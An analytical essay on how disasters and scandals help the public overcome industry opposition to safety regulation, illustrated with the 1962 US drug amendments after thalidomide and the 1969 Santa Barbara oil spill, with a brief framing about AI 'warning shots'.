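# How disasters and scandals help the public overcome industry opposition to regulation, and what this implies for AI

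## Why industries usually defeat the public, and how an event can change that

Safety regulation makes companies reduce the harm their products and operations do to other people. Its costs usually fall on a few firms, while its benefits are spread thinly across the public. Political scientists have spent decades explaining why the firms tend to win, even in democracies, where the public has nearly all the votes. They have also had to explain the exceptions, several of which came soon after a disaster or scandal. The United States tightened its drug law in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them abroad. It passed a law on oil spills in 1990, the year after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. Strict rules on artificial intelligence would likewise put much of their cost on a handful of developers. Some people who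 want those rules expect them only after a "warning shot", an event short of global catastrophe that makes policymakers or the public take a larger danger seriously.

### Five firms against 300 million people

Suppose a safety rule would cost five firms $200 million each and be worth $10 to each of 300 million people. The public's total gain would be $3 billion, compared with a $1 billion loss for the firms. If groups pursued their common interests the way individuals pursue their own, the public would get the rule.

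The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not voluntarily work for something that would benefit all of them, even when they agree unanimously on the goal and how to reach it. Each member knows that their own contribution will make no noticeable difference, and that they will share in any benefit whether or not they contribute. So each leaves the work to the others, which economists call free-riding. Olson compares this to inflation, where everyone might gain if everyone spent a little less, but nobody cuts their household budget to bring prices down.

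Suppose a rule would cost five firms $200 million each and benefit 300 million citizens by $10 each, and a $20 million campaign by either side would shift the chance of it passing by 20 percentage points. That shift is worth $40 million to each firm, so a single firm would come out ahead even if it paid for the whole campaign. The same shift is worth only $2 to each citizen, but $600 million to all of them together, which is thirty times what the campaign costs. Split equally, the campaign would cost each citizen less than seven cents. But no citizen has a selfish reason to contribute even that, because the campaign will succeed or fail regardless of their contribution. Someone would also first have to spend money finding 300 million people and asking them to contribute.

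Olson called a group "privileged" when it is small enough that at least one member would gain even if it paid the whole cost of acting. He called a large group "latent" because its members share an interest but don't tend to act on it. In the example, the five firms are a concentrated industry and the 300 million are a diffuse public.

Real industries look a good deal like the five firms. Olson cites a count of 421 trade associations in metal products, of which 153 had fewer than 20 members. Associations also give their members things that outsiders cannot get, such as trade statistics, credit references and help with collecting bills. A large group needs private benefits like these, or compulsion, to organise. Olson's most telling example is the American Farm Bureau. Farmers joined it for technical help from county agents whom the government paid, and the lobby grew out of that. Between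 1921 and 1933 its membership fell from 466,000 to 163,000. The Bureau was winning laws that farmers liked in those years, but farmers got the laws whether they joined or not. Olson attributes the fall to critics having forced a limit on how much the agents could do for the Bureau and its members.

The argument somewhat overstates the difficulty, though. American environmental groups raise small sums from people to protect things that everyone will enjoy whether or not they contribute. The Sierra Club had 180,000 members in 1980 and about 553,000 a decade later. Melnick (1998), in *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics*, attributes this mainly to members' sense of purpose, with help from foundation grants and from legal fees that the groups collected under environmental statutes. He judges Olson's model "not so much wrong as seriously incomplete", which seems fair. Free-riding makes it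 hard but not impossible for a diffuse public to organise, and the model leaves open what happens when somebody else does the organising.

### Wilson's table

The political scientist James Q. Wilson took up that question in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), which he edited. He sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits each fall on a few people or on many, and named the four combinations (DeLong's 1982 review of the book, *Models of Regulation*). Except for safety regulation, the examples below come from a Stanford business school handout, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001).

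| | Concentrated benefits | Diffuse benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated costs | Interest-group politics: telecommunications | Entrepreneurial politics: closing a tax loophole, safety regulation |
| Diffuse costs | Client politics: river and harbour works | Majoritarian politics: increases in welfare |

Safety regulation is called "entrepreneurial" after the person who does the organising that its beneficiaries will not do for themselves. If Olson's logic were the whole explanation, there would be very few laws of this kind, but there are quite a lot.

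Melnick, drawing on the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold, describes how the consumer advocate Ralph Nader put pressure on Congress. Nader labelled votes as pro-consumer or anti-consumer, reporters spread the labels, and challengers used them against sitting members. He did not try to organise consumers, which Arnold thought nearly impossible. Once Nader had roused people a few times, he no longer had to do it regularly, because the label alone worried some legislators. Environmental groups copied the method with a list of the worst voting records, which they called the Dirty Dozen.

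The public has more trouble organising for a safety rule than against a tax loophole, because the people the rule would save do not yet know who they are. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a textbook chapter by Charles Cameron of Princeton, gives "future victims of gun violence" as an example of a group that cannot organise for this reason. The same is true of the people whom a drug rule or a tanker rule would save. After an accident, some victims do know who they are, so a small part of the diffuse public suddenly has a large stake. These victims also have relatives and lawyers, and reporters want to talk to them.

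Wilson's categories have problems. Cameron points out that who bears the costs and who gets the benefits is partly a result of politics, so it is an awkward starting point for explaining politics. He prefers to sort issues by which side has organised. DeLong quotes another reviewer, who asked how the table applies when nobody knows who will bear the costs or get the benefits, which is usually the case with a new technology.

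### Quiet politics

Voting gives a diffuse public one easy way to act. Olson observes in a footnote that voting takes so little effort that people do it without weighing the return. He cites Samuel Johnson's remark that the English would not give twenty shillings to bring back the exiled Stuart kings, but would vote for it by twenty to one. But people must first know that there is an issue to vote on.

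The political scientist Pepper Culpepper uses the term "quiet politics" for policymaking on subjects that voters are not watching. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he studied corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. He traced managers' influence to their lobbying capacity and to the deference of legislators, and gave much less weight to campaign donations. Legislators defer because the subject is technical and the managers understand it. Governments refer such questions to expert committees, many of whose members the firms appoint, and journalists call the same managers for quotes. A legislator who goes along with the industry runs almost no risk, because hardly any voters will hear of it.

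Once voters are watching, the firms still have the same money, staff and expertise, but a legislator who sides with them may now lose their seat. The book's last chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, summarizes the finding as "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience means how much the public cares about an issue.

Some evidence from outside Culpepper's cases also supports his argument. The journal American Affairs describes a study by Mark A. Smith of well over two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, one of the country's biggest lobbying spenders, took a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. This support is weaker than it looks, because the issues that unite all of business are often ones that voters already follow. Olson had expected something similar for a different reason. A single industry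 is a small group, but business as a whole is a large one and has the same free-riding problem as other large groups.

Public attention is not always enough to defeat an industry. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) discusses two Swiss referendum campaigns. Business lost a prominent vote on executive pay. But on a proposed inheritance tax, which also drew public attention, the business associations stayed united, told the press that the tax would kill small and medium-sized firms, and helped to swing opinion against it. In Britain after the financial crisis, by contrast, the large banks stopped defending a common position when they realised that the government would impose structural reform whatever they said, and each argued about its own structure instead.

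Firms have plenty of reasons to split over regulation, and Melnick lists several from the history of pollution control. A company that has already bought clean equipment wants its rivals to have to buy it too. One that operates in many states may prefer a single national rule to fifty different ones. American makers of CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, backed an international agreement to restrict them once they saw that they could profit from it. The economist Bruce Yandle calls alliances between such firms and campaigners for regulation "Baptists and bootleggers", because Baptists favoured closing bars on Sundays for moral reasons and bootleggers favoured it to be rid of legal competition. Melnick adds, rightly, that the bootleggers are usually the junior partners. The CFC makers were slow to support restrictions, and Congress later taxed away their windfall.

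Companies also change sides when they can see that some law is coming, and they support the version that will hurt them least. In 1887, for example, the American railroads preferred a slow, court-like commission to an active executive agency. Industry support for a bill after a disaster is therefore poor evidence that the industry wanted regulation, and may suggest that the bill was the mildest option.

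### Policy windows

Public attention also runs out, often before anyone has drafted anything. The standard account of this comes from John Kingdon's book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which describes policymaking as three streams of activity. Rozbicka and Spohr (2015), in *Interest groups in multiple streams*, set them out as follows:

- In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as a problem that needs action. Statistics can do this, as can complaints about an existing programme, or a sudden event.
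- In the policy stream, specialists in government, universities and interest groups work on proposals, which compete for acceptance.
- In the politics stream, the national mood shifts, governments change, and organised groups apply pressure.

The streams run more or less separately. A law becomes possible when they meet, in what Kingdon called a policy window. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) describe a window as a time when people are paying close attention to a problem, a workable solution exists, and policymakers have both the motive and the opportunity to choose it. Most windows close unused. Attention tends to shift to another subject before anyone can work out a solution from scratch, so the solution probably has to exist before the accident.

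Kingdon's policy entrepreneur puts time and reputation into a draft proposal, perhaps for years, and pushes it when a policy window opens. The role overlaps with that of Wilson's entrepreneur, but Nader's skill was in rousing an inattentive public, while Kingdon's entrepreneur may only offer a bill once others have done that.

Cameron's chapter gives an example of what happens when there is no bill to pass. In September 2011, protesters angry about the 2008 financial crisis and the bank bailouts camped near Wall Street, and their slogan, "We are the 99%", made headlines. Some members drew up programmes of reform, but others rejected them because they thought that making feasible demands would legitimise the system they opposed. Cameron judges that the movement left no trace on American policy. That harsh judgement leaves out any slower effect on how people talk about inequality, but it is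 hard to name a law that the protesters won.

Industry is also active in all three streams. Rozbicka and Spohr stress that interest groups, unlike entrepreneurs, often want nothing to happen. They can dispute what the problem is before anyone discusses solutions. After an accident, for instance, a company will generally do better if people blame one careless employee than if they blame the whole industry's rules.

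Kingdon's scheme is easy to misuse. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, criticizes most scholars for applying it superficially. A window is by definition a time when a law can pass, so every law that passed had one, and pointing to the window doesn't explain why the law passed. The scheme is more useful as a list of things to check before the outcome is known: whether there is a proposal, who is promoting it, and whether the people in office have a reason to want it.

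### Focusing events

Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, made the first extensive study of the kind of event that can open a window. A focusing event is sudden, rare and harmful, and the public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time. The timing matters a good deal. A company and its regulator normally know about a hazard well before the public does, and have time to settle on a description of it. With a tanker on the rocks, nobody has much of a head start. (A slow release of company documents fits this definition badly, even where its political effects look similar.)

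Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that they led to different kinds of politics, depending heavily on how interest groups in the field had organised beforehand. The Exxon Valdez spill did highly visible damage and ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 had less concrete results. Its effects were intangible, and supporters and opponents of nuclear power had already divided into hostile camps, so each side could interpret the accident to fit its existing beliefs. The two cases differ in both visibility and prior polarisation, so comparing them alone cannot establish which mattered more.

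Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats getting a subject onto the agenda and passing a law as distinct phases, and an event can easily bring about the first without the second. Legislators may hold hearings, give speeches and introduce a dozen bills without passing any.

### The trouble with famous cases

People remember many disasters because a law followed. If we look for what well-known disasters have in common, we will therefore miss the ones that changed nothing, and it will seem that disasters nearly always lead to regulation.

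The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 shows that a scandal does not always unite the public behind regulation. The scandal was huge, the culprit was famous and the industry was lightly regulated. But Americans never agreed on what the collapse meant, as Prospect reports in an account of work by Culpepper and the political scientist Taeku Lee. Republicans tended to blame one wrongdoer, while Democrats tended to blame the system. In a survey soon afterwards, 31 per cent of Democrats and 14 per cent of Republicans agreed that too little regulation had caused the crisis. If scandals work by activating latent opinion, meaning a preference that many voters hold but do not act on until an event makes the subject prominent, there may have been little latent support for regulating cryptocurrency. The Niskanen Center's *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy*, which introduces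 an interview with the same two researchers, calls the record from scandal to policy change mixed, especially in the United States.

The opposite mistake is to credit an event with a law that was coming anyway. Concentrated industries sometimes lose without a disaster. Melnick attributes the severity of the 1970 Clean Air Act largely to rivalry between Senator Edmund Muskie and President Nixon. Muskie, the frontrunner for the Democratic presidential nomination, had made air pollution his issue, and Nixon tried to get ahead of him by proposing binding national standards. Muskie, criticized by public interest groups and at risk of being upstaged, responded with a bill that required a 90 per cent cut in emissions from new cars. Similarly, Congress considered amendments to the act in nearly every session of the 1980s and passed them in 1990, after George Bush had promised in his 1988 campaign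 to be the "Environmental President" and Democrats in Congress had strengthened his proposal. No single accident figures in Melnick's account of either law. To show that an event caused a statute, one therefore has to examine how far the bill had already progressed just before the event.

A victory may also fade. In 1955 the political scientist Marver Bernstein argued that most regulatory laws come out of brief bursts of public agitation. Once attention moves on, he argued, the new agency is left alone with the industry and eventually surrenders to it. The reformers of the 1960s and 1970s knew this argument, so they wrote strict deadlines, detailed rules and a right for citizens to sue into their statutes. Melnick thinks they largely succeeded. The provisions included in a law while the public is paying attention can determine whether it still works after that attention fades.

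Five questions help to keep these things apart, and they are worth asking of every case, including those in which no law followed.

1. Who was harmed, and how visibly? Photographs and identifiable victims leave an industry less room to dispute what happened than a statistical risk does.
2. Was a bill ready? If so, how far had it got before the event, and who was blocking it?
3. Was the industry united? Some firms may have had reasons to want a rule, or at least to want their rivals under one.
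4. What passed? A commission of inquiry is a much smaller result than a statute with deadlines and penalties.
5. What did the industry keep out? The comparison to make is between the final text and the strongest version on offer beforehand. Firms that cannot stop a law may still narrow it, delay it or choose who enforces it, and they may get preemption, a national law that displaces stricter state laws on the same subject.

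## Thalidomide and the 1962 drug amendments

The American drug law of 1962 is probably the most famous case of a disaster helping to overcome a concentrated industry's opposition to regulation. Senator Estes Kefauver had written the bill mainly to lower drug prices, and it was already fifteen months old when most Americans first heard of thalidomide. By then its opponents had removed most of the price provisions. The scandal revived the weakened bill, and Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that decides which medicines firms may sell, the power to refuse any new drug whose maker could not show that it worked. Yet thalidomide was an effective sedative, and the scandal was about the injuries it caused to unborn children.

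### The Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths of 1937

A disaster had also changed American drug law a generation earlier. In 1937 a Tennessee firm, S.E. Massengill, dissolved the anti-infective drug sulfanilamide in diethylene glycol, a chemical relative of antifreeze, so that it could sell the drug as a liquid. John Swann, the FDA's historian, explains in the agency's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* that the firm tested the product for taste and colour but not for toxicity, and that no law then required toxicity tests. *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development* puts the deaths at 105. Bills to replace the weak food and drug law of 1906 had been making little progress in Congress, but after the deaths they got serious attention. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required firms to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

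Theodore Ellenbogen, the government lawyer who drafted many of the 1962 law's provisions, had studied the history of the 1938 law. He said in an oral history interview (National Library of Medicine, *Theodore Ellenbogen*, 1974) that the 1938 bill had taken three Congresses, and that its section on new drugs "came in almost accidentally" because of the Elixir. So the proof-of-safety rule seems to have been a late addition to a bill that reformers prepared for other reasons. The rule did address what had gone wrong, since even a search of the published literature would have warned Massengill about the solvent.

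The 1938 Act left two gaps that mattered later. A firm did not have to show that its drug worked, and it could start selling the drug if the FDA took no action on its application within 60 days.

### A bill about prices

Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, opened hearings on the drug industry in December 1959. He believed that a few large manufacturers dominated the market and kept prices high, and witnesses told him about enormous mark-ups. The hearings also turned up a problem he had not been looking for when a former drug company executive, complaining about misleading advertisements, said that some of the advertised products didn't work.

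Accounts differ on who first proposed making firms prove that their drugs worked. Ellenbogen insisted that the Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW), which included the FDA, was already working on the idea, and that Kefauver picked it up when officials mentioned it at his hearings. Richard McFadyen, the historian interviewing him, had read the written records and thought that Kefauver had prompted the department to act. Either way, two groups in Washington were drafting proposals well before anyone there knew that thalidomide caused birth defects.

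Kefauver introduced his bill, S.1552, in April 1961. A patent gave a firm 17 years without competition, and he wanted to shorten that period and make firms license their drugs to rivals. The bill's supporters called it an antitrust measure. One volume of the hearings, the Senate Subcommittee on Antitrust and Monopoly's *Drug Industry Antitrust Act* (1961), covers six days of testimony on patents alone.

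The drug firms had an ally that patients were likely to trust, the American Medical Association (AMA). Tobbell's *Allied Against Reform* describes how the firms drew on their long relationship with it. Many doctors disliked the industry's advertising and blamed it for high medical costs. But the AMA was also fighting plans for government health insurance for the elderly. The industry argued that both fights were about the state taking over medicine, and AMA leaders agreed. Hugh Hussey, who chaired the AMA's board, told Congress that the physician, not the FDA, should decide whether a drug worked for a particular patient.

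Doctors' support let the industry present its case as a defence of the sick. Eugene Beesley, the chairman of its trade association, warned a House committee in June 1962 that needless delay in releasing a lifesaving drug could itself cause deaths. Theodore Klumpp, a drug executive and former medical director of the FDA, testified at the same hearings that a central authority would settle medical disagreements as "a totalitarian system" does. The Cry Wolf Project reproduces both statements.

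The White House had other priorities. Wilbur Cohen, the HEW official in charge of legislation, spent the first half of 1961 on schools and health insurance for the elderly. Kefauver's patent proposals were "problem number 37", he said in *Wilbur J. Cohen* (1974), another of the National Library of Medicine's interviews. In September 1961 his department told the Senate that it supported the bill's aims but not the bill itself. President Kennedy wrote to the Judiciary Committee on 11 April 1962 urging it to act, but by then a subcommittee had removed most of the patent provisions. Kennedy also suggested, probably a little later, that Cohen work out a compromise on patents with Kefauver. Cohen refused to try unless the president ordered him to, because he thought no deal with Kefauver would win over any opponent on the committee.

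### The "secret meeting" of June 1962

Cohen looked elsewhere for the votes. Senator James Eastland, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, had little interest in the bill but was willing to help the administration if the drug industry would not fight the result. Around the end of May, in a room next to Eastland's office, Cohen began negotiating with Lloyd Cutler, a lawyer for the drug firms, and an aide to the committee's Republicans. Eastland and the White House had promised to accept whatever the three agreed on. Nobody invited Kefauver's staff. Cohen preferred to have Cutler in the room because the Republican senators would have consulted Cutler anyway.

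After another meeting on 8 June, Senator Everett Dirksen offered twelve amendments that amounted to a substitute bill. The amendments surprised Kefauver, who telephoned Cohen. Cohen said he knew nothing about them, and Kefauver then denounced the "secret meeting" on the Senate floor. Later in June the secretary of HEW, Abraham Ribicoff, told a House committee that his department did not support the amendments, although Cohen had helped to negotiate them. When McFadyen suggested that they had "really sort of gutted the bill", Cohen did not object.

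This is close to a pure case of what Culpepper calls quiet politics. Few voters were following the bill, the subject was technical, and the industry's lawyer helped settle the text. Cohen reasonably saw nothing unusual in this, since he had sat through hundreds of such meetings on other bills.

How much thalidomide changed depends on how close the bill was to failing. Tobbell calls it "all but dead" before the news arrived. Cohen's account suggests that Congress might eventually have passed the version Cutler could live with. In that case, the scandal turned a weak law into a stronger one, which is a smaller effect than creating a law.

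### The harm abroad and the American trial

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in the late 1950s. It seemed an ideal sedative because patients apparently could not overdose on it, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Firms sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe, according to *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis*. Then doctors in several countries began seeing babies whose hands grew from their shoulders or feet from their hips. The German paediatrician Widukind Lenz sent questionnaires to affected families. About a fifth of the mothers mentioned thalidomide, and when Lenz asked about it by name, half said they had taken it. He announced his suspicion on 20 November 1961, and the drug came off the German market almost immediately. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that more than 10,000 children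 worldwide had birth defects.

The William S. Merrell Company had applied to sell thalidomide in the United States in September 1960. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician who had joined the FDA about a month earlier. She thought the evidence read more like testimonials than science, and sent the application back as incomplete before the 60 days ran out. Early in 1961 she saw a report in a British journal linking the drug to nerve damage. During the war she had studied how drugs cross the placenta, and she asked Merrell to show that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy. The company complained to her superiors, who backed her. The application was still open when the German news came, fourteen months after Merrell had filed it. The company withdrew it in March 1962.

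An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives a less flattering version, in which Kelsey had mislaid some of the company's papers and kept asking for more information partly to hide this. That story is based on one former colleague's recollection. Even the heroic version involves a lot of luck, because nobody at the FDA knew about the birth defects during most of those fourteen months.

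Thalidomide still reached Americans, because a firm could give an unapproved drug to doctors for "investigational use" without notifying the FDA beforehand. Merrell had sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. The FDA had assumed that the trial was a normal one, with a few dozen doctors. At least 207 of the patients were pregnant by one count, and more than 600 by Swann's. Swann reports about 17 American births with thalidomide injuries. He traces about ten of them to the trial and the rest to tablets that parents had brought from abroad.

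### How an old story became news

Helen Taussig, a children's heart specialist at Johns Hopkins University, saw babies in Europe who had been injured by thalidomide. She told the FDA about them in April 1962, and then told Congress. The New York Times and the Associated Press reported her warnings, but little happened. Kefauver's drug bill was failing, and a few months later his staff gave the Washington Post the story of how Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the American market. Morton Mintz's article ran on the front page on 15 July, and newspapers across the country picked up the story.

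The injuries in Europe were no worse in July than in April. A plausible reason for the different response is that the earlier reports had described a foreign tragedy, while Mintz's had an American heroine, and readers soon learned that the tablets might be in their own homes. One case cannot prove this explanation, however.

Thalidomide only loosely fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event, in which policymakers and the public learn of the harm at about the same time. Kefauver's office knew of the harm well before most voters did and chose when to tell them. He therefore helped to open the policy window, whereas the policy entrepreneurs Kingdon describes usually wait for one.

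On 1 August Kennedy sent the Senate seven further amendments, which tightened some of the provisions that the June negotiations had loosened. He also warned Americans at a press conference that they might have a dangerous drug in their medicine cabinets. His April letter shows that he already wanted some version of the bill, although the Cato essay describes him as going from opposing it to calling it too weak within a few weeks. On 21 August the Senate Committee on the Judiciary issued a second report, *Drug Industry act of 1962* (1962), to accompany additional amendments. Both houses passed the bill unanimously. The House approved the final text on 4 October by 347 votes to 0, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 87th Congress*. Kennedy signed it on 10 October, 87 days after Mintz's article. Nobody who had backed the June amendments voted against the bill, which suggests how politically risky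 open opposition had become.

Time's *New Drug Law* (1962) credited the 1962 drug amendments to the national shock over thalidomide rather than to Kefauver's three-year investigation. The shock does seem to explain the timing. But Cohen thought that "you could have gotten a bill passed saying 'We're against thalidomide'", and that the earlier negotiations were needed to settle what the law would contain.

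### What the law required

The text of the U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962) covers much more than the testing of new drugs:

- A firm must supply "substantial evidence" that its drug has the effect it claims. The act defines this as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. In practice it came to mean randomised trials in which neither doctor nor patient knows who is getting the drug.
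- The FDA has 180 days to approve an application or offer the firm a hearing, and the firm may not sell the drug until the agency approves it.
- The government may require a firm to report animal tests before it tries a drug on people, to get signed agreements from the doctors running the trial, and to keep records. Doctors must obtain patients' consent, unless they judge this unfeasible or against the patient's interests.
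- Factories must follow good manufacturing practice, register every year and accept an inspection at least once every two years.
- Labels and advertisements for prescription drugs must print the generic name at least half as large as the brand name, and advertisements must summarise side effects.
- HEW can suspend a drug immediately if it poses an imminent hazard to public health.
- Drugs that the FDA had cleared between 1938 and 1962 got two years' grace, after which the agency could withdraw any that lacked evidence of efficacy.

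Cohen was proudest of the manufacturing rule. He had studied the history of the 1938 Act and asked which provision would have done the most good by 1962 if Congress had passed it then. He expected the next disaster to involve something other than thalidomide, and wanted a rule that would still be useful in thirty years. This was an unusual way to use a policy window, since most of the pressure that summer was to prevent the accident that had just happened.

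### What the industry kept

The firms kept their patents and their prices. The act's only patent clause requires HEW to answer the Patent Office's questions about drugs. Inspectors may see records of how a firm makes its drugs, but not its pricing data, financial data or most of its sales data. Kefauver had wanted every manufacturer to need a federal licence, but the act only made them register. He had also failed to make doctors prescribe the cheaper generic version of a drug where one existed. Time magazine did not expect the law to lower the price of any drug, and thought it might raise some by a few cents. Tobbell finds that the industry's pricing and profits were much the same afterwards.

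The industry did not get preemption. The act leaves state laws in force unless they directly conflict with it.

Some firms also had less to lose than others. Time magazine judged that the leading companies already met high standards, so most of the burden would fall on weaker competitors, some of which might go out of business. Melnick found the same pattern in pollution control. The large drug firms may therefore have found the law easier to accept, but there is little sign that they wanted it for that reason, since their executives had testified against it.

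At the height of the scandal, Kennedy announced a 25 per cent increase in FDA staff. Congress expanded the agency's powers, but a few months after Kennedy's announcement it cut the extra funds that would have paid for the new staff, according to John Connor of the drug firm Merck. Connor was complaining that the agency could not cope with the paperwork, which was an argument against the new rules as well as for a bigger budget.

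The trade association had meanwhile set up a Commission on Drug Safety in the summer of 1962, with about half its members from industry and half from academic medicine. The association funded it for eighteen months, and it made 116 recommendations, including that the FDA consult panels of outside experts and that a permanent advisory body be created. Tobbell argues that this alliance with academic doctors gave the industry a say in drug policy and helped it fend off later reforms. Swann counts the FDA's use of expert advisory committees among the improvements that followed 1962. Both can be right, because the understaffed agency needed the expertise and many of the people who had it also worked with drug companies.

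### A safety failure and an efficacy law

The FDA could already reject unsafe drugs under the 1938 Act, and thalidomide's problem was that it was unsafe. The Cato essay calls Kefauver an opportunist for using thalidomide to pass a requirement that drugs be effective. Congress responded with an efficacy rule because one was already in the drafts when the public wanted action, and Congress had only a few weeks of intense attention in which to act. A bill designed around thalidomide would have focused on testing drugs for safety in pregnancy and on the distribution of experimental drugs.

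The efficacy rule was somewhat related to safety. Before 1962, the FDA had sometimes argued that an ineffective drug could not be safe, because a patient who takes one takes a risk with no benefit. The new standard also ruled out testimonials, and Kelsey's first objection to thalidomide had been about the quality of the evidence.

The critics go further and claim that the 1962 law would not have stopped thalidomide. The Cato essay quotes two drug researchers, William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who wrote in 2007 that laboratories did not commonly use the strain of rodent needed to reveal the danger, and that the trials of the day were too small to detect it in newborns. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* also notes that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in pregnant rats and mice, the most common laboratory animals.

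One reply with some force is that the new trial rules addressed how thalidomide had actually reached Americans. The rules might not have revealed the danger, but a company that had to report its trial and keep records would have found it harder to give an untested drug to 20,000 people. The FDA would also have known where to find the tablets, which in 1962 it had to mount a national campaign to recover. A second reply, also with some force, is that proper trials take time. Thalidomide's effects came to light fourteen months after Merrell applied, and a firm that had to run controlled trials might well still have been waiting. The Cato essay fairly answers that delay protects Americans only if people in other countries take the drug first.

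### Peltzman's estimate

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman provided the best-known support for Beesley's warning to the House committee that regulation would lead to deaths by delaying good drugs. Peltzman projected how many new chemical entities (drugs with a new active ingredient) the FDA would have approved after 1962 had the law not changed, and found that the actual number was 61 per cent lower. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide* reports a similar drop of 66 per cent in the raw figures, from an average of 46.2 approvals a year before the law to 15.7 in the decade after it.

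A fall in new drugs is a loss only if some of the missing drugs would have been good. Peltzman concluded that some would have been, and compared the law's effect to "an arbitrary marketing quota". If he was right, people have died because firms never developed drugs that would have saved them.

The main reply is that many drugs sold before 1962 were useless. The law led the FDA to review every drug it had cleared for safety alone between 1938 and 1962 (*Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, 2012). By the mid-1980s the agency had found roughly 1,000 of some 3,400 products ineffective. This helps the law's defenders, but perhaps only partly. If 30 per cent of the old drugs were useless, a rule that blocked all the useless drugs and no others would have cut new approvals by about 30 per cent, which is half of Peltzman's figure. The comparison is rough, because the review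 covered many products that were not new chemical entities.

A bigger weakness of Peltzman's method is that it attributes to the law everything that changed after 1962, even though thalidomide itself must have made companies, doctors and regulators more cautious. For example, Tobbell reports that in July 1963 the medical director of the drug firm Eli Lilly complained that the number of researchers testing drugs for his company had halved in two years, and he blamed the new paperwork. But the new rules on trials had taken effect only that February. His complaint did have some basis, since a survey with 650 replies from 75 medical schools found that academics expected to do less drug testing because of the regulations.

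The Cato essay also blames the law for the rising cost of developing a drug, from $179 million in the 1970s to $2.56 billion by the early 2010s, in constant dollars. But an increase that continued for fifty years is hard to attribute to a single law passed at the start.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter's history of the FDA offers another explanation of the agency's caution. Nachlis (2018), in *Pockets of Weakness in Strong Institutions*, draws on it to argue that regulators guard their reputation. The public and Congress will punish them for approving a drug that maims people, but patients who would have benefited from a delayed drug mostly never find out. Those patients are also a diffuse public, even harder to organise than the future victims of a bad drug. This account weakens Peltzman's case against the statute, since officials who had just lived through thalidomide would probably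 have slowed down under the old law too, but it supports the complaint that they became too slow.

The 1962 law probably caused a substantial fall in useful new drugs, though the size of the loss remains uncertain. An assessment of the law should include its harms, even though most of them were invisible.

### Why the FDA's power lasted

Bernstein predicted that a regulator would weaken once the public lost interest. The FDA's control over new drugs has not weakened, probably partly because the approval procedure changed. Under the 1938 Act, a drug could go on the market after 60 days if the FDA did nothing, but after 1962 a firm had to get the FDA's approval first, whether or not the public was paying attention. Carpenter calls the FDA the world's most powerful regulatory agency, and Nachlis attributes most of that power to this veto.

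The agency had much less power over a drug once it had approved it. Nachlis traces attempts to restrict tranquillisers, sedatives and stimulants from the 1940s to the 1980s, when between a sixth and a quarter of Americans used such drugs in any given year. Officials and legislators repeatedly worried about overuse and addiction, held hearings and wrote rules, but achieved little. By then doctors were used to prescribing the drugs and patients to taking them, and the harm built up over decades instead of becoming front-page news all at once.

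## The 1969 Santa Barbara oil spill

On 28 January 1969, a well that Union Oil was drilling about six miles off southern California blew out, and a week later the oil reached the beaches of Santa Barbara, a wealthy seaside city. Well before the blowout, Congress had been working on some of the laws that people often credit to the spill, which include the National Environmental Policy Act and much of the environmental law of the next few years. People also often credit the spill with the first Earth Day. Above all, many residents wanted drilling in the Santa Barbara Channel to end, but within a year the companies were drilling there again.

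### The blowout at Platform A

The federal government controls the seabed more than three miles from the California shore. *Offshore Oil Spills*, a 1970 law review article by Nanda and Stiles, describes how the Interior Department sold 71 leases in the Santa Barbara Channel in February 1968 for a record $603 million. Many local people objected, but the department held no public hearing in Santa Barbara. Union, Texaco, Gulf and Mobil jointly paid the highest price, $61.4 million, for the tract where Union then put Platform A.

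Drillers line a well with steel pipe, called casing, and cement it in place so that oil and gas under pressure cannot escape into the surrounding rock. *Blowout in Santa Barbara Channel* (Doumani and Price, 1970), a Library of Congress report, says the federal minimum was 300 feet of outer pipe, plus a second pipe reaching a quarter of the well's depth. The fifth well at Platform A was 3,479 feet deep, so the second pipe should have reached about 870 feet. But the department's regional supervisor could waive casing rules, and his office let Union drill with 239 feet of outer pipe and no second pipe. Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog on offshore safety, lists the missing casing among the industry's costly attempts to save time and money.

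When the crew pulled the drill out, gas and mud shot up the hole. They sealed the top of the well within 13 minutes, but oil and gas broke out through its unlined sides and came up through the sea floor. The head of California's State Lands Commission said that the state's own casing rules, which did not apply that far offshore, could have prevented the accident. So the blame fell on the federal regulator as well as the company.

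Union plugged the well on 7 February, but oil seeped from the sea floor for months. Nobody measured the spill accurately. In March an American official told a United Nations committee that it was probably 3,000 to 6,000 barrels, while evidence at a Senate hearing put it at 78,000 barrels by the hundredth day. *Santa Barbara Well blowout*, an entry in the incident records of the federal ocean agency NOAA, gives 100,000 barrels up to December. The estimates cover different periods, which explains part of the gap but probably not most of it.

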